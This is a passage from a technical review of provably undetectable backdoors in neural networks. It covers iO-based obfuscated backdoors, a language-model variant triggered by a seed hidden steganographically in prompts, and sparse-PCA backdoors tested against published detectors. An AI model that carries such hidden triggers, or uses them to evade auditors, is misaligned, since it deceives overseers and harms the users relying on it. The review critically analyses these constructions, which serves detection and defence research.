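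But statistical closeness no longer holds at such strengths. For $m=10$, the theorem's threshold is about $2^{-10}$, or $10^{-3}$, whereas these experiments used a $\kappa$ of around $10^{-9}$. At that $\kappa$, an honest matrix has fewer than $10^{-60}$ solutions on average, so an auditor with unlimited time who found the planted vector would know it was no accident. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa consider it plausible that no efficient test can tell matrices with a planted vector from honest ones, but this is a conjecture.

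One efficient attack limits how small $\kappa$ can be. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, is guaranteed to find the planted solution if it stands out enough from the alternatives. In tests with up to 50 columns and a ratio $n/m$ of 10 to 3, LLL failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, which is $10^{-5}$ for 50 columns. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices. They don't report trying stronger relatives of LLL such as BKZ, which take longer but find shorter vectors, so the conjecture needs harder tests.

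They also checked the rows of a planted matrix with 30 rows and found no sign that the entries weren't Gaussian. This check could hardly have detected the planted vector, because it subtracts each row's average before measuring the skewness and tails. The planted vector in these experiments consisted entirely of plus signs, so the only unusual thing about a row was that its average was almost exactly zero.

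### Proving who trained a model

The same mechanism could help an honest trainer prove where a model came from. A laboratory that suspects someone of passing off its model as their own could reveal $z$, and anyone could check the claim by querying the model on all zeros and on $z$. If the outputs are almost identical, the laboratory knew a vector that nobody could have found efficiently from the weights. In the range the theorem covers, planting this proof barely changes the distribution of models, so it can't noticeably reduce their average accuracy.

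The laboratory can prove its claim by revealing $z$ only once, because everyone who sees $z$ can then make the same claim. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which would convince others that the laboratory knows $z$ without disclosing it. Such proofs usually require a lot of computation for complicated statements, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check consists of running the model twice.

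The watermark that Ngo and colleagues proposed depends on a separate program that a thief with the files could disconnect, whereas this scheme has no separate part to remove. However, the theorem guarantees only that nobody can forge a proof for the original model. It does not cover a thief who alters the weights. Adding a little random noise to the first layer would spoil the cancellation, and the laboratory's vector would no longer prove anything.

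## Can any network, including a language model, be backdoored through obfuscation?

The white-box backdoors described so far sit in a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and few commercial networks have such a layer. If Snoogle could rewrite a whole network so that nobody could follow its workings, it could hide a signature check in any model. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a cryptographic tool for rewriting programs in this way, but Goldwasser and colleagues judged in 2022 that its guarantees "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". iO hides the differences between two programs only if they compute the same function, whereas a backdoored model and its clean version give different answers on activated inputs.

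Alkis Kalavasis, Amin Karbasi and four colleagues presented *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The paper gets around this obstacle by comparing both models with a third, which has a backdoor that no input can open. The third model therefore computes the same function as the clean model, so iO applies to that pair. It differs from the backdoored model only in one stored string, and no efficient test can tell the two strings apart. The argument covers almost any network, but it works only if honest firms obfuscate their models too.

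### What iO promises

An obfuscator takes a Boolean circuit, which is a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and returns another circuit that gives the same output on every input. Suppose one circuit computes $(x+1)^2$, another computes $x^2+2x+1$, and idle gates are added to the smaller one until they are the same size. If the obfuscator achieves indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), no efficient algorithm can determine from the obfuscated circuit which of the two was the original.

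*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an obfuscator that does this perfectly but is far too slow to use. It lists all circuits of the original's size in alphabetical order and returns the first one that computes the same function. It would return the same circuit for both of the circuits above, so the result reveals nothing about the original except its size and function.

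Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not promise to hide anything about the function a program computes. Barak and colleagues, who introduced iO in 2001, also studied a stronger goal, the "virtual black box", which would reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn by running the program. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes iO as the workable substitute. It cites a proof by Goldwasser and Rothblum that efficient iO is the best possible obfuscation, meaning that whatever an obfuscated program leaks, anyone could also learn from any other program of the same size that computes the same function.

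### From network to circuit and back

An honest firm that wants to obfuscate a network first has to turn it into a circuit. Let $f$ be a trained network with $n$ inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1. Let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, so if no input changes by more than $t$, the output changes by at most $Lt$. The circuit reads the first $k$ binary digits of each input and calculates the network's output from them. Ignoring the remaining digits changes the output by at most $L/2^k$. The firm then obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a ReLU network.

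Converting the circuit back into a ReLU network runs into the problem that Shamir raised. The network's output can't jump, but a binary digit jumps between 0 and 1 as a number crosses certain boundaries. Kalavasis and colleagues adapt a solution by Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the network makes $2n+1$ copies, each shifted slightly more than the last, and runs the circuit on all of them. The shifts are so small that each coordinate comes too close to a boundary in at most one copy, so at least $n+1$ copies decode correctly. The network outputs the median of the results, which lies within the range of the correct ones because those are the majority.

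Together, the bounds for the two conversions imply that the obfuscated network's output differs from the original's by at most $7L/2^k$. For $L=1{,}000$ and $k=23$ binary digits, that is less than 0.001. An obfuscated loan classifier without a backdoor would therefore make the same decisions as the original, except on applications almost exactly at the threshold.

Snoogle trains a network honestly, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network in the same way. The only difference is that Snoogle edits the circuit just before obfuscating it.

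### A branch that needs a seed

Snoogle divides each input $x$ into its high-order digits, $w$, and some low-order digits that it can change without anyone noticing. The low-order digits have room for two strings, $p$ and $\sigma$. Snoogle then picks a random seed $s^*$ of $\lambda$ bits and feeds it to a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches it to a string $r=G(s^*)$ of $2\lambda$ bits. It also generates a signing key and a verification key. If $C$ is the honest circuit, the edited circuit is

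$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}\hat C(w) & \text{if } G(p)=r \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } w,\\ C(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The circuit $\hat C$ can compute anything. For the bank's classifier, it always outputs a score $c$ that means approval. The backdoor key consists of the seed and the signing key. To activate the backdoor in an application, Snoogle writes the seed into $p$ and a signature of $w$ into $\sigma$.

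The signature serves the same purpose as in the 2022 construction, but it can't overcome the limits of iO by itself. Every genuine verification key has valid signatures, so a circuit whose backdoor used only a signature check would always compute a different function from $C$.

The branch's condition, which uses the generator $G$, may be impossible to satisfy. There are $2^\lambda$ seeds but $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of $G$'s output length, so at most one string in $2^\lambda$ has a seed. With 128-bit seeds, the chance that a truly random string has one is below $10^{-38}$. If $r$ has no seed, no input can open the branch. If $r$ came from the generator, it has a seed, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a random string.

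Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator rather than a hard logic puzzle. With a puzzle, Snoogle might store a formula that some assignment of true and false satisfies, while a harmless model stored one that no assignment satisfies. Telling the two kinds apart is hard in general, but the usual hardness conjecture is only that every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas. A tester might happen to have the solution to Snoogle's particular formula written into its code. A pseudorandom generator is secure for randomly chosen strings, so no test prepared in advance can do noticeably better than guessing.

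### Why the obfuscated models look alike

The proof is what cryptographers call a hybrid argument. It replaces the clean model with the backdoored one in two small steps and shows that no efficient distinguisher notices either of them. The three circuits, before obfuscation, are these:

| Circuit | Stored string $r$ | Can an input open the branch? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | There is no branch |
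| Intermediate | Truly random | Almost certainly not |
| Backdoored | Output of $G$ on a secret seed | Yes, with the seed and a signature |

The intermediate circuit adds the branch to the clean one. With probability at least $1-2^{-\lambda}$, the random string has no seed, so the two circuits give the same output on every input. If they are also the same size, iO guarantees that no efficient distinguisher can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage. The chance that the string does have a seed adds at most $2^{-\lambda}$ to that advantage.

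Replacing the random string with $G(s^*)$ gives the backdoored circuit. If a distinguisher could detect this change, someone could use it to break the generator. They would take a string of unknown origin, store it in the circuit, generate signature keys, obfuscate the result and run the distinguisher on it. They could do this without knowing the seed, if there was one. From the distinguisher's output they could learn whether the string was random, which the security of the generator rules out. This argument only works if the obfuscator is efficient, since the person attacking the generator has to run it, so the alphabetical obfuscator cannot be used here.

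By the triangle inequality, a distinguisher's advantage in telling the clean model from the backdoored one is at most the sum of its advantages in the two steps, and that sum is negligible. The conversion back into a network uses only the obfuscated circuit, so it can't give the distinguisher any new information.

The proof in the appendix has a notational error. The intermediate circuit should check whether $G(p)=r$, but the appendix has $G(p)=G(r)$, and $r$ can't serve as a seed because it is as long as an output of $G$. With the correct comparison, the proof works as described.

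Only the first step uses iO. The intermediate and backdoored circuits are indistinguishable even without obfuscation, since they differ only in the stored string. If every honest firm added a branch with a random string to its models, Snoogle could hide its backdoor without obfuscation. Honest firms don't do that, so Snoogle needs obfuscation to hide that its model has a branch at all.

The proof also needs a condition that Kalavasis and colleagues don't state explicitly. iO's guarantee covers only circuits of equal size, and the backdoored circuit is larger because it includes a generator and a signature check. An honest firm must therefore add enough idle gates to match that size, or the size of the obfuscated model could reveal the backdoor. If all firms padded their circuits to a standard size, there might often be room for a signature check, but the theorem covers only honest procedures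 that leave enough room.

### What the theorem gives Snoogle

Assuming that one-way functions and efficient iO exist, the theorem covers every honest procedure that trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it. Snoogle can choose any error $\varepsilon$ and plant a backdoor that changes each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and brings the output within $\varepsilon$ of the chosen score $c$. The work grows polynomially with circuit size but depends on $L$ and $1/\varepsilon$ only through their logarithms, so it is manageable in principle even for a very sensitive network.

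The backdoor is white-box undetectable and therefore also black-box undetectable. Like the signature backdoor of 2022, it is unelicitable. Kalavasis and colleagues list non-replicability as another advantage over the random Fourier backdoor, whose key any customer can work out from a single purchase. With the new backdoor, each customer learns the seed but still needs a new signature for every application.

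The obfuscation paper says that non-replicability follows directly from the security of signatures. It does follow that customers can't make new inputs that pass the check, which is what matters most to Snoogle. But the formal definition also requires that an outsider be able to find natural adversarial pairs as well as any customer can. In the 2022 proof, the outsider did this by replacing Snoogle's verification key in his own copy of the model. He can't do that if the model is obfuscated, so the formal claim needs a further argument, which the obfuscation paper doesn't give.

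Obfuscation matters for making the backdoor undetectable, but it isn't needed to protect the secret signing key. The construction stores only the verification key, so someone who read the circuit still couldn't sign anything. This contradicts the paper's claim that obfuscation is essential to non-replicability because a reader of the network would otherwise see the signing key.

The proof that activation works also has a gap. It uses a theorem for converting circuits into networks that assumes nearby inputs give similar outputs. This is false for a backdoored circuit near an activated input. The gap is easy to close because Activate produces numbers with exactly $k$ binary digits, and a tiny upward shift leaves those digits unchanged. All but one of the $2n+1$ copies therefore decode to the activated input, so the median of their outputs is the one Snoogle wanted.

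A more practical difficulty is fitting the key into the input. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit Ed25519 signature take up 640 bits. They fit in an ImageNet picture using the lowest bits of fewer than 0.5% of its colour values. A loan form with five fields would need 128 spare bits in each, more than a 64-bit number holds. The theorem avoids this problem by treating inputs as real numbers with as many digits as necessary, but a bank would not accept a requested amount with forty decimal places.

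### Hiding the seed in a prompt

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Because tokens are discrete, a circuit can represent them without rounding. But text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of concealing one message inside another.

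They assume a pair of functions, here called Hide and Reveal. Hide takes a prompt $t$ and a secret string of bits $m$ and returns an altered prompt. Reveal recovers the string, so that

$$\text{Reveal}(\text{Hide}(t,m))=m$$

for every prompt and every string. Their example is a dictionary in which each word has a correct spelling that stands for 0 and a common typo that stands for 1.

They then define a backdoored language model in terms of two others, an honest model $f$ and a malicious model $\hat f$. The backdoored model behaves approximately like $f$ unless the string that Reveal extracts from the prompt satisfies a secret condition, in which case it behaves like $\hat f$. In their construction, the condition is that the string is a seed for the stored value:

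$$\tilde f(t)=\begin{cases}\hat f(t) & \text{if } G(\text{Reveal}(t))=G(s^*),\\ f(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trainer converts this into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. By the same hybrid argument as before, the result is white-box undetectable compared with an honest model of the same size that has gone through the same process. To activate the backdoor, the key holder submits $\text{Hide}(t,s^*)$ in place of $t$.

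This lets the key holder do much more than change a loan decision. A bank might use a language model to read customers' letters and update their accounts. If a letter contained the hidden seed, a different model chosen by Snoogle would take over and could write or do anything the bank's system allowed. Kalavasis and colleagues give the examples of a student changing academic records and someone manipulating ticket prices.

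The construction depends heavily on Hide, which the paper assumes exists and doesn't build. The paper describes Hide as leaving the apparent meaning of the text unchanged, but the formal definition requires only that Reveal recover the string, so a function that replaced the whole prompt with gibberish could satisfy it. The informal requirement is hard to meet. With the typo dictionary, which hides one bit per word, a 128-bit seed needs a prompt of at least 128 words, about 64 of which would contain typos. Subtler methods could spread the seed over choices between synonyms or phrasings, but a short prompt might still be unable to hold the seed.

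The language-model version also omits the signature, so it is not claimed to be non-replicable. A signature has to cover the rest of the prompt, but hiding it in the prompt changes the words it should cover. Numerical inputs avoid this problem because hiding a signature in their low-order digits leaves the high-order digits unchanged. In the text version, a customer who extracted the seed from one activated prompt could put it into any other. Kalavasis and colleagues leave even the definition of non-replicability for language models to future work.

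The size condition is also harder to meet. The backdoored circuit contains two language models, one honest and one malicious. Unless they share most of their parts, an honest developer would have to roughly double the size of its model by adding idle gates, which would bring it no benefit.

### Would an honest firm obfuscate its model?

The earlier criticism of Moitra, Mossel and Sandon's work was that ordinary training doesn't produce obfuscated programs. Kalavasis and colleagues address this by making obfuscation part of the honest training procedure. They think an arbitrary training procedure is unlikely to allow a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, so some restriction on the clean models is necessary. This leaves open whether anyone would have a reason to follow the procedure they chose.

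Kalavasis and colleagues argue that firms would obfuscate their models. Many developers of large language models keep their weights secret and answer queries on their own computers, which is expensive. If a firm could hand out an obfuscated model, its customers could run it themselves without learning how it worked or reusing its parts. The researchers compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. Obfuscation might also protect personal information in the training data from attackers who examine the weights, though they acknowledge that it can't prevent attacks that rely only on the model's answers.

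These are real reasons to want obfuscation, but the argument requires more than iO provides. A firm needs virtual black-box obfuscation if it wants an obfuscated model to reveal nothing beyond what its answers reveal. This has been proven impossible for some specially designed programs. It may still be possible for ordinary networks, but the definition of iO doesn't guarantee it.

The bank can also refuse obfuscated models, or insist that an auditor it trusts see the original network. Obfuscators are randomised, but if Snoogle gave the auditor the original circuit and the random numbers it used, the auditor could run the obfuscator again and check that the result matched exactly. The auditor would then detect a branch that Snoogle had added between conversion and obfuscation, while the bank would still see only the obfuscated model. This check would not catch a backdoor in the weights of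 the original network, such as the random Fourier backdoor.

### The cost of iO

The theorem requires an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, but such an obfuscator can still make programs enormously larger. In early constructions for a restricted kind of program, the obfuscated program's size grew at first as $s^{10.92}$, where $s$ is the size of the original, and later as $s^5$, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to obfuscate all polynomial-size circuits under well-studied assumptions, but again with only a general polynomial bound on the overhead.

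Even $s^5$ growth would make an obfuscated neural network far too large to build. ResNet-18, the image classifier that Ngo and colleagues backdoored, performs about 1.8 billion multiplications per ImageNet picture, and each takes hundreds of gates or more. That suggests a circuit of around $10^{12}$ gates. Its obfuscated version would have around $10^{60}$, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

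Recent work has made parts of the process much faster. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced a slow step in earlier schemes with simple matrix products. In a June 2026 revision, they estimate that this makes the step at least $2^{118}$ times faster, and that it now takes less than $10^{-31}$% of the total time needed to run an obfuscated program. Even if the improved step took only a nanosecond, one run would therefore require over $10^{16}$ years of computing. They write that iO "remains far from practical". Their scheme also relies on a new and little-tested variant of Learning With Errors.

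Small experiments with obfuscation are possible. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team that includes Suegami, can need over six hours to obfuscate a 4-bit circuit, and that the resulting file can take up 50 gigabytes. A function of four input bits fits in a table with 16 rows, whereas a network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures takes 24,576 bits of input. The team is part of Privacy and Scaling Explorations, whose roadmap goal for the third quarter of 2026 was to obfuscate a program with about 64 input bits, or at least estimate what hardware this would take.

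Future quantum computers could also weaken the basis for the theorem. The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on elliptic-curve problems that a large quantum computer could solve, unlike the lattice problems behind the random Fourier backdoor. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several iO candidates that should resist quantum attacks, including one based on another new variant of Learning With Errors.

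### What follows for an ordinary released model

The theorem doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in an ordinary set of published weights. Those weights come straight from training, while the theorem's clean models are obfuscated circuits converted back into networks. If a developer released one of these as a normal transformer, anyone who opened the file would see that it was something else. An auditor could reject it because it had been deliberately made unreadable, even if she couldn't tell whether it contained a backdoor.

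The theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every possible network. Such a detector would have to distinguish clean obfuscated networks from backdoored ones, which would break either indistinguishability obfuscation or the pseudorandom generator. This holds even though obfuscating a real network still takes too much computation, because the theorem concerns what an efficient algorithm can do in principle. A successful detector for ordinary models must therefore rely on features of how people train them, or fail any model it cannot read.

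Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether weaker cryptography than iO would be enough, and whether faster, heuristic obfuscation could make the attack practical. A heuristic method might defeat existing detectors, but the hybrid argument would no longer show that better detectors must fail. Neither approach would by itself make the theorem apply to ordinary weights. For that, Snoogle would need a backdoor whose weights looked like the result of normal training.

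## Do the proofs extend to networks trained end to end?

Every white-box proof so far, except the one that uses obfuscation, needs a layer whose honest distribution is known exactly. The proof for random Fourier features, for example, puts vectors of unknown origin into the first layer and gets either an honest network or a backdoored one. This doesn't work when training adjusts every weight, because trained weights depend on the data and on each other, nobody can write down their distribution, and replacing a trained layer with outside vectors would break the network.

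Two papers from May 2026 try to get around this for ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights and prove a theorem about what the noise can hide. Eggen and colleagues rely on a conjecture and don't add noise. Both start from the second white-box construction of 2022, which uses a ReLU network and relies on a problem called sparse PCA.

### Sparse PCA

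Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most. In the detection version of sparse PCA, someone receives $m$ lists of $d$ numbers and must decide which of two distributions they came from:

$$\mathcal N(0,I_d)\quad\text{or}\quad\mathcal N(0,I_d+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

Under the first, all the numbers are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. Under the second, the lists vary more along a secret direction $v$, where the variance is $1+\theta$. The vector $v$ has length 1 and only $k$ nonzero entries. If these entries are equal in size, each of those $k$ coordinates has variance $1+\theta/k$.

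Suppose there are a million lists of a million numbers, and $k=100$. With $\theta=1$, the hundred special coordinates have variance 1.01 instead of 1. A variance estimated from a million samples has a standard error of about 0.0014, so the special coordinates exceed 1 by about seven standard errors. The largest chance fluctuation among a million ordinary coordinates is about five standard errors, so checking each coordinate's variance finds the signal. With $\theta=0.2$, the special coordinates exceed 1 by only about 1.4 standard errors, and the check fails.

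In general, the check stops working when $\theta$ is well below

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{m}},$$

which is 0.37 in the example. The hardness assumption that Choudhary and colleagues use is that below this level, for $k$ up to about $\sqrt d$, every other efficient test fails too.

The evidence for this comes from the planted clique problem. The problem starts with a graph of $n$ points in which each pair is connected with probability one half. Then $k$ points chosen at random are all connected to each other. In a graph of a million points, the largest fully connected group that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 100 is unusual. But nobody knows an efficient way to detect such groups when $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2019 that an efficient algorithm for sparse PCA in the range thought to be hard would also solve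 planted clique.

This assumption can't guarantee the negligible advantage that cryptographers want, because counting a graph's connections is a weak but efficient test for a planted clique. Planting the group of 100 adds about 2,500 connections to a total that varies by about 350,000, which gives the test an advantage of roughly 0.003. That advantage shrinks only polynomially as the graph grows.

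### The random ReLU network of 2022

The honest network in this construction has a hidden layer that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ for $m$ random Gaussian vectors $g_i$, and it answers $+1$ if the average of these values exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Training chooses only $\tau$. Snoogle draws the vectors $g_i$ from the second distribution instead of the first and keeps $v$ as the key. To activate the backdoor, it adds a multiple $\lambda v$ of the key to the input, which changes at most $k$ coordinates. The extra variance along $v$ makes the hidden units respond more strongly and pushes the average over the threshold. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

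Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability by the same kind of reduction as for random Fourier features, but their lemma allows too strong a signal. It states that the two distributions are indistinguishable for any $\theta$ up to a constant when $m$ is proportional to $d$ and $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. As written, this covers the example with $\theta=1$, which a simple check detects. When $k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the signal must weaken as the network grows for the distributions to remain indistinguishable.

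When the signal is weak, the key gives almost no advantage. For an input of length $\|x\|$, the average in an honest network is close to $0.40\,\|x\|$, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. Suppose the original input has length 1 and $\theta=0.2$. Adding $2v$ raises the average from 0.40 to about 0.96. Someone without the key can raise it to about 0.89 by adding any other vector of length 2 at right angles to the input.

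The honest network isn't much use either. The 2022 analysis assumes that all ordinary inputs have length 1, so their averages are all close to 0.40 and a threshold can hardly separate them. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this construction and present it to show that their approach is general.

### Hiding a signal under added noise

Choudhary and colleagues apply the idea to classifiers that people might download from a public repository. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The backdoor changes only the fully connected layers. Adding a faint pattern to any image is supposed to make the classifier choose one class that the attacker selected. The pattern is the same for every image, so the backdoor is replicable.

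The theorem compares two altered versions of a trained classifier, one with Gaussian noise added to some of its weights and the other with the same kind of noise plus a signal along a secret sparse direction. An auditor who subtracts the original weights and rescales the result gets samples from one of the two sparse PCA distributions, where $m$ is the number of altered columns of weights and $\theta$ measures the signal's variance relative to the noise's. If $\theta$ is far enough below the threshold, no efficient test can distinguish the two versions with more than a vanishing advantage.

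The noisy version counts as clean only if the noise is too small to overcome the classifier's usual margin. A separate theorem shows that the signal reaches the output if the secret direction is nearly perpendicular to ordinary features and weights and if the affected units respond to ordinary images reasonably often.

The proof for networks with several altered layers has a weak step. The secret direction in each layer depends on random choices made in the layer before it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that nobody can efficiently recover those choices from the weights. But the proof doesn't rule out a test that detects a relationship between two layers without recovering the secret in either.

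### What the experiments found

The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), each on three collections of images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. These are averages over ten runs, in percent. The last column gives the success of the same trigger on a clean classifier with added noise:

| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Trigger success | Success on clean |
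|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.8 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 29.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 12.4 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
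| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 |

The backdoor works, although its success on traffic signs varied a lot between runs. The noisy classifiers' accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of the originals', and they gave the same label as the originals to between 97.2% and nearly 100% of test images.

Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on 90 backdoored classifiers and 90 noisy clean ones. Adding up their results gives these counts:

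| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless here. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance but still missed more than two thirds of the backdoors.

Measuring accuracy is a much simpler test, and it works better for at least some networks. ResNet-18 on SVHN lost almost no accuracy when it received only noise, averaging 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. When backdoored, it lost nine points, averaging 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. An auditor who rejected every version below 93% would pass nearly all the noise-only ones and catch most of the backdoored ones. The definition of undetectability allows this test because it gives the auditor access to the data. If the theorem applied to networks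 of this size, no such accuracy gap could exist. A user who didn't know the original's accuracy might still accept the backdoored version as a mediocre model.

### The tested signals were too strong for the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to these experiments because their signals were far above the threshold. For the vision transformer, with $d=384$, $k=19$ and ten altered columns, the threshold is about 15, while the reported signal strengths were between about 6,400 and 12,500. Signals in the other two networks were also at least hundreds of times the threshold. The theorem's assumption describes growing networks and doesn't set an exact limit for any one size, but a factor of several hundred is too large to dismiss as a missing constant.

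The theorem requires the signal to become vanishingly small compared with the threshold as the network grows. Choudhary and colleagues say the strengths they report are compatible with the theorem because the ratio $\theta/k$ shows no systematic increase with $d$. But a ratio that stays level doesn't meet the requirement, and three networks of different designs can't establish a trend.

The experiments also depart from the theorem by using a secret direction that isn't sparse in the weights' own coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues reply that it is sparse after a rotation, and that Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation. But every direction is sparse in some coordinate system, because the direction itself can be an axis. Sparsity therefore constrains the secret direction only if the coordinates are fixed before it is chosen. In the experiments, the coordinates and the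 secret direction both come from the network's response to the trigger.

### What the original weights would reveal

According to the paper, an auditor gains nothing from knowing the original weights. This is correct for the theorem's comparison between pure noise and noise with a backdoor, since the person running the reduction knows those weights too. But an auditor with an authentic copy of the original could compare the files and see that someone had changed the weights. Within the theorem's range, she couldn't tell whether the change contained a backdoor, but she could refuse to use the altered model either way.

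In the experiments, she could tell which of the two she had by comparing it with the original. When she subtracts the vision transformer's original weights from a backdoored version, the noise left in each column has a length of about 20, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The signal typically has a length of 80 or more and lies along the same line in every column, so at least 94% of the total squared difference would lie along a single direction. With pure noise in ten columns, the best single direction would account for only about 13%. For the ConvNet, where the signal was weakest, the figures are about 50% and 3%. She could detect the backdoor with standard PCA, which takes a fraction of a second at this size.

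The auditor often won't have the original weights to subtract, because an attacker who trained the classifier himself can publish only the altered version. She can make the comparison if he modified a model that someone else had already published.

### Using a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference distribution by comparing backdoored weights with weights taken directly from training. They argue that a classifier's internal representation must already contain directions that separate one class from another. They strengthen one of these directions so that a trigger pushes images of a chosen source class into a chosen target class. The idea resembles concept activation vectors, which interpretability researchers use to find the direction that corresponds to a human concept.

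The experiments used ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Each of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair had ten runs. The trigger succeeded 93% of the time on average, with a range of 85% to 100%. The vision transformers lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. ResNet18 lost up to nine, falling from 93% to 84% in one of the tissue experiments. That drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "negligible clean accuracy degradation".

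The same triggers also worked on clean models 53% of the time on average. In two cases the backdoor raised the success rate by only four percentage points. These figures may understate how easy the clean models are to fool, because the researchers optimised each trigger for the backdoored model. The paper doesn't report how often triggers optimised for the clean models work.

The defences included pruning weights, limiting their size and adding noise to them, each restricted to a loss of about five points of accuracy. The table shows seven of the 16 cases, with the trigger's success in percent. The last column gives the lowest success that any of these three defences achieved:

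| Network | Source and target | Clean model | Backdoored model | After best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Basophil to eosinophil | 19 | 96 | 73 |
| ResNet18 | Erythroblast to basophil | 49 | 90 | 54 |
| ResNet18 | Lymphocytes to debris | 27 | 88 | 35 |
| ViT | Basophil to eosinophil | 0 | 89 | 75 |
| ViT | Lymphocyte to monocyte | 25 | 98 | 44 |
| ViT | Car to truck | 91 | 95 | 93 |
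| ViT | Fat to background | 96 | 100 | 100 |

Eggen and colleagues conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without ruining the model. But in the erythroblast and lymphocytes-to-debris cases, the best defence removed most of the backdoor's effect, bringing the trigger's success rate to within eight points of its rate on a clean model. This comparison is rough because they didn't apply the same defences to clean models.

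They also tried two detectors. Neural Cleanse didn't identify the target class in any of the 16 cases. SmoothInv, which is designed to reconstruct a trigger from a single image, found effective triggers for other classes as well, so it couldn't reliably identify the real target.

### Why undetectability is only a conjecture here

The 2022 reduction needs Gaussian weights and a random secret direction, and this construction has neither. An auditor can estimate the direction by comparing the network's internal responses to two classes, and with ten classes there are only 45 pairs to try. Eggen and colleagues therefore assume that she knows both the direction and the strength of the signal. They conjecture that she still couldn't tell whether training produced the signal or someone planted it, because trained weights already vary strongly in some directions.

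The auditor's difficulty, then, is that she doesn't know what normal weights look like. She could find out by training some honest models and measuring how strongly their weights vary along the same directions. The conjecture assumes that she lacks the data, computing power or expertise to do this. The 2022 definition doesn't, since an efficient distinguisher with the training data can run an efficient training procedure repeatedly. The assumption is also hard to justify for the networks in these experiments, because each started from publicly available weights and needed only five passes through a small set of images.

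Another problem is that the conjecture concerns a layer that the auditor never sees. The researchers put the signal in an extra layer, then merge that layer into the output layer so the finished network has its usual architecture. Their analysis of how a signal might be hidden among the weights applies to the extra layer before the merge. Merging leaves the auditor with fewer numbers to examine, which could make detection harder, but the researchers don't analyse the distribution of the merged weights.

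The strength of the signal, $\theta$, also matters. On the blood cell data, raising $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the trigger's success rate from 24% to 97% without reducing accuracy. At $\theta=1$ the trigger always worked, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Eggen and colleagues admit they can't say which strengths would be hard to detect.

### How the two papers criticise each other's approach

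Eggen and colleagues object that Choudhary and colleagues treat noisy weights as a clean distribution, and that their proof assumes ReLUs, while many modern networks use smoother functions. In the second objection, they confuse two theorems: the theorem that the signal reaches the output uses ReLUs, but the theorem on undetectability concerns only the distribution of the weights. The objection also has little bearing on most of the experiments, because in ResNet-18 and the vision transformer the backdoor changes only the final layer, which no ReLU follows.

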